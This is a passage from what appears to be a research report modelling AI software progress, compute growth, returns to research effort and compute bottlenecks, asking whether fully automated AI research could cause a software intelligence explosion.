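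Patel and Han give two reasons why their experiment's results might not apply to the largest models. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad data, so careful data selection helps them more. Also, many improvements in model design prevent large training runs from failing but don't save compute at small scale. These improvements allow developers to use more compute, so it is hard to classify them as either compute or software gains.

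### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study reported for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7 times.

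The missing gains could come from improvements that help more at larger scale, as Forethought describes. Before 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. It was then replaced by the Transformer, which processes many tokens in parallel. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap widened because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

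Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers alone would have raised efficiency 352-fold, and the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling another 3.7-fold. The total gain they could reconstruct was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a developer with a very small budget (10^16 operations), the same years of research might have brought only a 20-fold gain.

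The extrapolation is very long, because the largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters and the results have to hold over several further orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments may also have missed better settings for large LSTMs, which hardly anyone has tried to scale. But the conclusion fits a review of past advances by researchers at the University of Chicago. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents their finding that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

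If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the measured rate of software progress depends on the old model that researchers compare new ones with. Consider a developer who uses the same modern design every year but increases training compute 4.1-fold annually. The design is a mixture of experts, a Transformer that uses only part of its parameters for each token. Suppose it starts out 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM:

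| Year | Training compute | Efficiency relative to an LSTM | Efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |

Nobody has invented anything during these years, yet software appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. It doesn't appear to improve at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

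This changes the form of f. The usual recurrence treats effective compute as S × C, where S can keep rising while C stays fixed. In the table, S is roughly proportional to C^0.35 when the LSTM is the reference, so effective compute rises as about C^1.35. Today's developers still get no more than nine ECI points from ten times the compute, because the slope k comes from families of Transformers and already includes their advantage at scale. It would be a mistake to add software gains that happened only because compute was growing to those nine points.

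The difference matters most if compute stops growing. With separate terms, Ho and colleagues calculate that software alone would still add about 0.3 units of ability, or seven ECI points, a year. If much of the past software progress depended on scale, the gain would be smaller, because researchers would have to find new techniques that work at the existing scale. Ho and colleagues assumed that software progress doesn't depend on scale, because they had too little data to test the assumption.

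Small experiments could also miss the most valuable ideas. A technique that makes a small model slightly worse might make a large one much better, but a company that tests ideas only on small models would discard it.

### How fast training compute is growing

From 2012 to 2018, the compute used for the largest training runs doubled about every 3.4 months, according to work cited in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). That is more than elevenfold a year. Growth has since slowed, and Epoch AI now puts it at roughly fivefold a year for frontier language models. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1-fold a year, which covers a wider group of notable models.

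Even fivefold growth is faster than the 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI chips, so the largest training runs must be using a rising share of that stock, running for longer or getting more out of each chip. None of these trends can continue forever, but a developer that devotes only a tenth of its R&D compute to final runs can still raise that fraction for a few years.

Growth in the training compute of the most advanced models is becoming harder to observe. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that figures for closed models, especially recent ones, are much more limited. None of the estimates of software progress above includes a model released in 2026. A modeller therefore knows the latest values of I fairly well but has to guess the compute that produced them.

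### Compute spent after pretraining

The scaling laws above describe only pretraining. Developers now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often ones with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This has produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use more compute per question.

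According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for other models. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds nine points, a rise of six points a year requires effective compute to grow about 4.5-fold annually. Growth in training compute alone could supply that. A rise of 14 points a year requires about 33-fold annual growth.

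GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale although it used less training compute, so training compute alone cannot explain the gain. With their value of k, achieving the same gain only by adding training compute would have required about 28 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that early reasoning models reduced the training compute needed on some benchmarks roughly tenfold. However, these models cost much more to run.

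If a modeller counts only training compute, the gain from longer reasoning looks like better software, even though longer reasoning uses extra compute every time the model runs. A reasoning model also has a range of values of I rather than a single one, depending on how long it is allowed to think.

Developers also depart from Chinchilla scaling on purpose. Patel and Han report that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data as is Chinchilla-optimal for their size. A smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run, both when serving customers and during reinforcement learning. Its score therefore understates the capability of the best model the developer could have trained with the same compute.

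Nobody has a reliable law for the returns to compute used after pretraining, and Epoch AI finds too little public data to estimate a trend. Individual techniques have typically reduced the compute needed by a factor of five to 30, but those figures don't show how often new techniques appear. Ideally, the recurrence would have separate terms for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used per answer, because doubling one may not raise capability as much as doubling another.

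### Forecasting time horizons from compute

Despite these problems, compute can be a useful predictor if its relation to capability has been stable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* asks how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. Its model of software progress, introduced earlier, leaves out AI labour. It adds the assumption that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens it by γ percent. In the long run,

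growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + λ/β × growth of experiment compute)

The second term is the long-run growth of software efficiency, as in the no-feedback baseline. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, time horizons grow in proportion to total R&D compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

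The forecast also depends on γ staying constant as models grow. To test this, the paper compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The same γ fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, explaining 91% of the variation within groups. Gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text. Correcting for that raised the explained variation to 95% but didn't completely remove the levelling off. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured on METR's tasks.

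For future compute, the paper uses OpenAI's spending projections, which the press reported in 2025. In these projections, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The 50% time horizon then reaches one month of work in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that. A milestone three doublings away arrives on time, one six doublings away is 18 months late, and one ten doublings away is almost four years late.

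The paper also varies its main assumptions. If γ declines as compute grows, which the levelling off suggests, a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If their number keeps growing while the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

A larger problem is that the forecast assumes a steady trend from 2019 to 2025. Ho and colleagues note that METR's original study found signs of a faster trend in 2024, with doublings every four months instead of seven. If that change came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, a forecast based on the old relation between compute and capability could underestimate future growth. It would also do so if AI were speeding up research. But the new methods need compute too, so a chip shortage could also slow them.

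## Returns to research effort

A model with feedback needs to say how much faster software improves when researchers put more work into it. Most models of AI feedback take their answer from the economics of ideas, and in particular from the Jones equation in the no-feedback baseline:

dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

As before, S is software efficiency and L is the amount of research labour.

- δ, the productivity of each researcher, sets the pace of progress but doesn't affect the shape of the curve.
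- λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ = 1, twice the staff makes twice the progress per month. Economists expect less than that, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, which they call stepping on toes. If λ = 0.7, doubling the staff raises the speed by only 62%.
- β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Economists call this fishing out, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

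Reviews of many earlier estimates, cited in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), found a fairly strong stepping-on-toes effect and a weaker fishing-out effect in research in general.

The returns to research effort, r, is the ratio λ/β, which set the long-run growth of software in the baseline. With r = 2, each doubling of effort eventually doubles efficiency twice.

### When AI does the research

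Now suppose AI can do every research task as well as people can. Research labour is then L = C × S, as in Ord's fixed-compute case, where C is the compute that runs AI workers. (This assumes that better software makes models cheaper to run by the same factor as it makes them cheaper to train.) Putting this into the Jones equation gives

dS/dt = δ × (C × S)^λ × S^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × S^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on S is the p of the earlier sections, so p = 1 + λ − β. Better software adds workers, which raises p by λ, but also makes the next improvement harder to find, which lowers p by β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ > β, which is equivalent to both p > 1 and r = λ/β > 1.

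Papers use the letter r for two different numbers, however. Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, while most of the literature defines it as λ/β, as this report does. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, Ord's r is 1.25 and the other is 2. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write φ for 1 − β, so their version of the condition is φ + λ > 1. They also include human staff in the equation, but the staff's contribution becomes negligible once AI workers vastly outnumber them, which could happen quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas these companies employ thousands.

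Cunningham and colleagues describe two loops: software's effect on its own improvement, which contributes 1 − β to the exponent, and AI labour, which contributes the rest. Evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors puts the first contribution well below 1, so acceleration depends on AI labour. Before full automation, AI labour contributes less than λ. For example, if a 1% gain in efficiency raises total research labour by 0.5%, r has to be above 2 for growth to accelerate.

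Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion because the model increases the number of equally capable workers without making any of them smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence whenever that was more useful.

### Eth and Davidson's imaginary lab

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the two effects with a lab whose chips can run one AI researcher. It writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and later four. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

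| | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if the number triples each time | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if the number rises by half each time | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months needed | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each requires only one and a half times as many, the doublings get faster, and infinitely many of them take eight months in total. Assuming that adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive, the number of papers required grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) per doubling, so r is 0.63 in the slow case and 1.71 in the fast one. At r = 1, the number of papers doubles each time, and growth is exponential.

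It would be a coincidence for r to be exactly 1. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might nevertheless keep growth close to exponential by restricting AI research when progress seemed too fast and relaxing the rules when it seemed too slow, much as many countries tightened and loosened COVID restrictions.

Progress can be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r = 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined. In their more extreme case, r = 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. The first year then brings about five years of progress at the current rate, the second brings a year and a half, and the third brings about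 one year.

### What happens when compute keeps growing

In those examples, the lab never buys another chip. Suppose instead that compute grows steadily at rate g, and call the growth rate of software efficiency x. Since L = C × S, AI labour grows at g + x. As in the baseline, x can stay constant only if L^λ and S^β grow at the same rate:

λ × (g + x) = β × x

Dividing by β gives x = r × (g + x), and solving for x gives

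x = g × r / (1 − r)

If compute grows at rate g, AI labour also grows at g, which makes software grow at r × g. Better software adds more labour, which raises software growth by a further r² × g, then r³ × g, and so on. If r is below 1, these contributions add up to g × r/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, the sum is infinite and there is no steady growth rate.

If research is fully automated, software efficiency grows at the same rate as compute when r = 0.5 and four times as fast when r = 0.8. In the second case, if compute doubles once a year, software efficiency doubles four times, a 16-fold gain. If human researchers did the work instead and their number doubled every year, software efficiency would grow only 0.8 times as fast as compute. Full automation can therefore speed up software progress fivefold without an explosion.

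If training compute also grows at g, effective compute grows at g + x, or g/(1 − r). The next table shows the results for a developer whose compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does, assuming that ten times the effective compute still adds nine ECI points.

| r | Growth of software efficiency | Growth of effective compute | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | g | 5 |
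| 0.5 | g | 2g | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4g | 5g | 23 |
| 0.9 | 9g | 10g | 47 |

When r is below 1, long-run capability growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving g halves every entry in the last column. But the forecaster has to know r accurately, because raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the forecast.

Software growth also takes time to approach its long-run rate. If λ = 1, the gap between software's current doubling time and its long-run doubling time halves whenever compute doubles. For example, if software efficiency doubles every month just after full automation, compute doubles every year and r = 0.8, then the long-run doubling time is three months. The actual doubling time is two months after one year and two and a half months after two years. A forecast of software growth based only on g and r would be too low during that period.

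If compute stops growing and r is below 1, the percentage growth rate of software efficiency falls towards zero. Efficiency still rises. With λ = 1, it eventually grows linearly if r = 0.5 and as the fourth power of time if r = 0.8. Above r = 1, the percentage growth rate can rise even with fixed compute, and compute growth no longer determines capability growth.

### Estimates from chess and other software

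If effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A modeller can therefore estimate r from the work of human researchers, before AI does any of it. But it isn't obvious what to count. Economists have measured effort by research spending or the number of full-time researchers, and have measured results by patents or productivity. A study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that r was about 0.32 for the US economy. When Erdil and colleagues repeated the calculation, they got about 0.25.

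Software seems to give higher returns. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises results from Erdil and colleagues, whose best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate the Elo gain from every update. The Elo gain from extra computing time is also known, so Erdil and colleagues could convert each update into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r ≈ 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 would also fit the data.

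For four other kinds of software, the only data on progress was an average rate over several years. The estimates of r start with a wide range of possible values and update it on that average, using the number of authors who published in the field to measure research effort.

| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Computing time needed for a given strength | 0.83 |
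| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Efficiency of solvers | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Compute needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed for training | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | Efficiency of solvers | 3.5 |

None of these estimates differs from 1 by a statistically significant amount. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

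Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because it has the best data. Eth and Davidson rely more on the image recognition estimate because image recognition uses deep learning, like current AI, while the version of Stockfish in the chess data did not. The chess estimate is slightly below the threshold and the image recognition estimate is slightly above it, so the conclusion depends partly on whether data quality or similarity to current AI matters more.

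Another problem with the image-recognition data is that they measure the efficiency of training, while the threshold at r = 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI workers. Eth and Davidson reply that the two have improved at nearly the same rate. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train image-recognition models of a given quality halved every 16 months, and the compute needed to run them halved every 15 months. Developers can also use more efficient training to produce a smarter model.

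### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

Eth and Davidson also look for evidence outside AI. Across many types of algorithm, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. That suggests r ≈ 4, though they warn that the assumptions are questionable. An earlier report by Davidson found r ≈ 7 for computer hardware and r ≈ 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. The hardware values are probably somewhat too high because they include savings that came from larger factories and more practice rather than from research.

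Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate for AI. Training efficiency leaves out methods that developers apply to a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these methods give a threefold gain a year, about the same as better training algorithms. Counting both would double the growth rate of software. If research effort grew equally fast in both areas, total effort would grow at that same rate, so r would double too. Eth and Davidson think r could double again if the measure also included new capabilities.

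This leads them to an r of roughly 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because compute grew throughout the historical record, so researchers may have kept finding easy improvements that worked only at each new scale. Those opportunities would run out with fixed hardware. They end with a probability of 30% to 60% that progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts its simulations from a similar estimate, a 60% chance of acceleration.

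The adjustments for new capabilities and fixed hardware are mostly guesses, and each could change r by a factor of two, which is more than the difference between most of the measured values and 1.

### Estimates for language models

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) repeated the analysis for language models. When they measured effort by the number of papers, the central estimate was higher than for image recognition or reinforcement learning, and the whole 90% range was above 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three fields. They calculate that if r stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

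Papers are a poor measure of the work that goes into training language models, so Ho and Whitfill also used data on OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They assumed that software efficiency tripled each year. To combine staff and compute into one measure of effort, they weighted each by its share of research spending, guessing that compute made up about two-thirds. This gives r ≈ 0.96, just below the threshold.

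The result depends heavily on the weights, as the same figures show:

| Measure of effort | Growth a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 2.3-fold | 1.3 |
| Staff and compute | 3.2-fold | 0.96 |
| Compute only | 3.7-fold | 0.85 |

The estimate of r is just as sensitive to the rate of software progress. With the combined measure of effort, the 2.5-fold to tenfold range from the first section gives an r of 0.8 to 2.0.

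A forum comment, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, shows that growth rates are weak evidence of how much labour contributes to algorithmic progress. It estimates that companies improved their algorithms three- to fourfold a year while doubling their labour and quadrupling their hardware. If labour caused all of the improvement, r would be between 1.6 and 2, but if hardware caused all of it, adding AI workers would achieve almost nothing. When Ho and Whitfill treat experiment compute as a separate, fixed input, all their estimates fall below 1.

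Ideas also come from outside the group a study counts. For example, the Transformer's residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers, were inspired by work on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that effort has grown more slowly in universities than in companies. If so, including universities would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r, although ideas from outside the companies may be less useful for the largest models.

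Headcounts also treat all researchers as equally able. If a field attracts less able people as it grows, its useful effort grows more slowly than its headcount, so the true r is higher than the estimate. The true r is lower than the estimate if the newcomers are more able.

### How far past returns can be extrapolated

Economists developed the Jones equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. After full automation, research labour could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years, and nobody has tested the equation in those conditions. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation doesn't limit how much work can happen in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They mention an alternative model by the economist Philip Trammell,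 in which the existing level of software limits how much extra labour can achieve. This model is more realistic, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

Past growth rates are also a poor guide to how fast an explosion would be. When effort and efficiency grow steadily, the ratio of their growth rates determines λ/β but not λ or β separately, and p depends on both. Suppose r = 1.4 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If λ = 1, each doubling takes 18% less time than the one before, and the singularity comes after 5.6 months. If λ = 0.5, each takes 9% less time, and it comes after 10.6 months.

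Training runs would delay it further, even if developers used some of their efficiency gains to make each run shorter than the last, as Eth and Davidson propose. If the first run took two months and each later one took 10% less time, infinitely many runs would fit into 20 months. Davidson's model suggests that retraining would make the path from full automation to superhuman AI one to three times as long. It is unclear how much developers can shorten training without giving up the gains that keep r above 1.

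Ho and Whitfill also question the quantities the model uses. A huge number of copies of GPT-2 would contribute almost nothing to research, and nobody knows whether an AI twice as smart is worth two researchers or a thousand. Greater intelligence might make research far more productive, which would raise r. But intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than effective compute, so using it as the measure of progress would lower r. They recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress comes from better data.

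Even if r is above 1 at first, it can't stay there forever. A fixed set of chips can run only so many different programs, and one of them must be the best. Once that program is found, r is zero, because further research can't improve the software. If r fell by 0.1 with every tenfold gain in efficiency, it would reach 1 after a 10,000-fold gain if it started at 1.4, but after only a 100-fold gain if it started at 1.2.

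Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit on software progress should lie just above the first AI that can do all AI research. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations from birth to the age of about 30. The largest AI training runs had already reached nearly 10^26 when they wrote, and they expect the first fully automated researchers to need far more. If the brain estimate is roughly right, training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning. This is evidence that better software is possible, but not of how much research each improvement would take, which is what r measures.

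## Limits from experiment compute and remaining human work

In Eth and Davidson's imaginary lab, twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. Real researchers also have to test their ideas, because they can rarely tell from theory which techniques will improve a model, and most tests need chips. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

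Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how sceptics continue the argument. AI researchers might waste less compute than people do, but eventually they would be using every chip as well as possible. Ideas would still be getting harder to find, so each further improvement would take more experiments, and progress on fixed hardware would slow.

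### How easily labour replaces compute

Economists analyse such problems with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. The version with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) is

F = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research input, which replaces L in the Jones equation. E is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, human or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ).

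Suppose the weights are equal, E and L both start at 1, and AI raises L to 10 while E stays fixed. If σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

Even infinite labour could not raise F above 1/0.5 = 2. If σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5 and

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3

with no ceiling. Other values of σ give:

| σ | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
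|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

A tenfold increase in labour has similar effects across much of this range of σ, so we could learn little about σ from the early stages of automation. The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6.

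Whitfill and Wu work out what fixed experiment compute does to the condition for an explosion, once AI can do all the research labour:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1, because labour can eventually make up for the missing compute.
- If σ = 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute, that means 3, which none of their central estimates reaches.
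- If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find. A fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

These conditions concern the long run. At σ = 0.91, a singularity is impossible if β is positive, but research input could still rise a thousandfold, which most people would call an explosion.

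Before anyone had estimated the elasticity of substitution for AI research, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that a value this low would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought objects that the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold in the data behind such estimates, while automation could raise research labour by several orders of magnitude. Elasticities measured over longer periods are also closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful.

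### What four AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023), all up to 2024. They assume that each company buys its research as cheaply as it can and that AI did none of the research. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, such a company uses more compute per employee, and the size of the change reveals σ:

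ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company with σ = 0.5 uses 41% more compute per employee, while one with σ = 2 uses four times as much. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute appear to be strong substitutes.

However, this version treats a given amount of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. Frontier models grew enormously over that period, and researchers may need to test ideas on models of nearly that size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input that researchers need is

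frontier-scale experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is the number of useful smaller experiments that fit into the compute of one frontier training run. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. With this input, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

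In a made-up example, the same facts can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, compute becomes ten times cheaper, frontier training runs grow 100-fold, and a company uses 100 times as much research compute per employee. If we measure raw compute, a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold increase in use per employee, so σ = 2. If we count frontier-scale experiments instead, each costs ten times as much as before, but the company runs the same number per employee, so σ = 0.

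The data are too weak to decide between these versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training compute in every year, as the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in this ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the true ratio over time could bias both estimates. The assumption is a bigger problem for the frontier-scale version because it makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so experiments per employee vary only with staff numbers.

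The ratio of research to training compute could be anywhere from 1:3 to about 9:1, depending on what counts as research. By Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs used only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that producing data takes around 20% of compute.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with other data and methods:

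| Variation | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction for other influences on wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently moves the raw-compute estimate below 1, the most important threshold. The ceiling at σ = 0.89 is still above 300 with equal weights. The frontier-scale estimate stays near or below zero, although all of these variations share the assumption that makes the number of experiments constant.

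The paper's argument for the raw-compute version is that it uses better data. Its argument for the other version is that adding training compute to the analysis changed σ completely, which shouldn't have happened if the raw-compute version were correct.

Better records could settle much of this. Companies know how much compute they used each year on experiments of each size, and those figures would replace the assumed ratio. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well techniques that succeed in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they carry over reliably, raw compute is the better measure. Few organisations could afford a full test, which would need a frontier-sized training run. It would be cheaper to check whether past advances came mainly from the laboratories with the most compute.

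### Smaller experiments

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to respond to a shortage of compute by running smaller experiments and extrapolating. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 accurately from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

Smaller experiments would help, but in Whitfill and Wu's model they don't change the condition for an explosion if their size stays a fixed fraction x of a frontier run. Shrinking experiments to a thousandth of full size gives researchers a one-time thousandfold increase in the number they can run. To keep relieving the shortage, AI would have to learn from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of the size of a frontier run. It is also probably easier to predict how a known design will perform at a larger scale than whether a new technique will work there.

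Past software progress gives reason for caution, because so many of the gains depended on scale. From Gundlach and colleagues' work, Tadepalli calculates that of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold came from techniques that work equally well at every scale. (The total is about twice the 3,360-fold given earlier, but the gains that depend on scale dominate either way.)

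But Gundlach and colleagues found this dependence through small experiments. A researcher might therefore spot a valuable technique early by comparing how quickly two designs improve with compute, instead of comparing their scores at one size. Gundlach and colleagues, however, already knew which inventions had succeeded.

Forethought also points out that frontier training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can run far fewer frontier-scale experiments than it could ten years ago. At today's growth rates, the number falls by about a third each year. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it has.

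That is a fairly strong objection to σ = 0, under which extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all. It is weaker against values between 0 and 1, because the number of researchers has grown quickly. The leading companies may also have kept up the number of experiments they run by getting a larger share of the world's chips. And if much of the measured software progress came from growing scale, steady progress doesn't show that researchers could do without large experiments.

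### Better-chosen experiments

AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment. Eth and Davidson imagine them finding bugs before a run begins, predicting which ideas will fail, stopping a run once its result is clear, and comparing every result with all earlier ones.

The possible gain from using experiment compute better depends on how much of it companies waste today. If half goes to experiments that fail because of bugs or that a better researcher would never have run, removing the waste doubles the number of useful experiments. If 90% is wasted, the gain is tenfold. Once no waste is left, further gains would require AI to find more informative experiments than the best ones people know how to design.

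Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that speedup is possible without more compute, it reaches or exceeds the ceilings for σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.71 with equal weights. Economic estimates of σ can't capture this effect because they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better.

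Forethought considers it implausible that the maximum speed is less than ten times today's, and doubts that it is less than 30 times. From this it infers that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, whereas the usual calculation derives the maximum from σ. Its judgement about the maximum is informed opinion rather than measurement, based on conversations with researchers and a list of possible savings. The 0.83 figure also assumes equal weights. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, a maximum of 30 times today's speed would require σ to be about 0.89.

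Forethought thinks the exact value of σ within its preferred range makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the difference seems to appear sooner in the first table, where 1,000 times the labour raises research input tenfold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

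### Cheaper experiments

The reply that changes the mathematics most is that better software makes experiments cheaper. If software efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. Efficiency then multiplies both inputs. Since doubling both inputs in the CES formula doubles the output,

F(S × E, S × L) = S × F(E, L)

and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1, whatever the value of σ. Forethought believes this undermines the objection completely, because the supposedly fixed input is no longer fixed.

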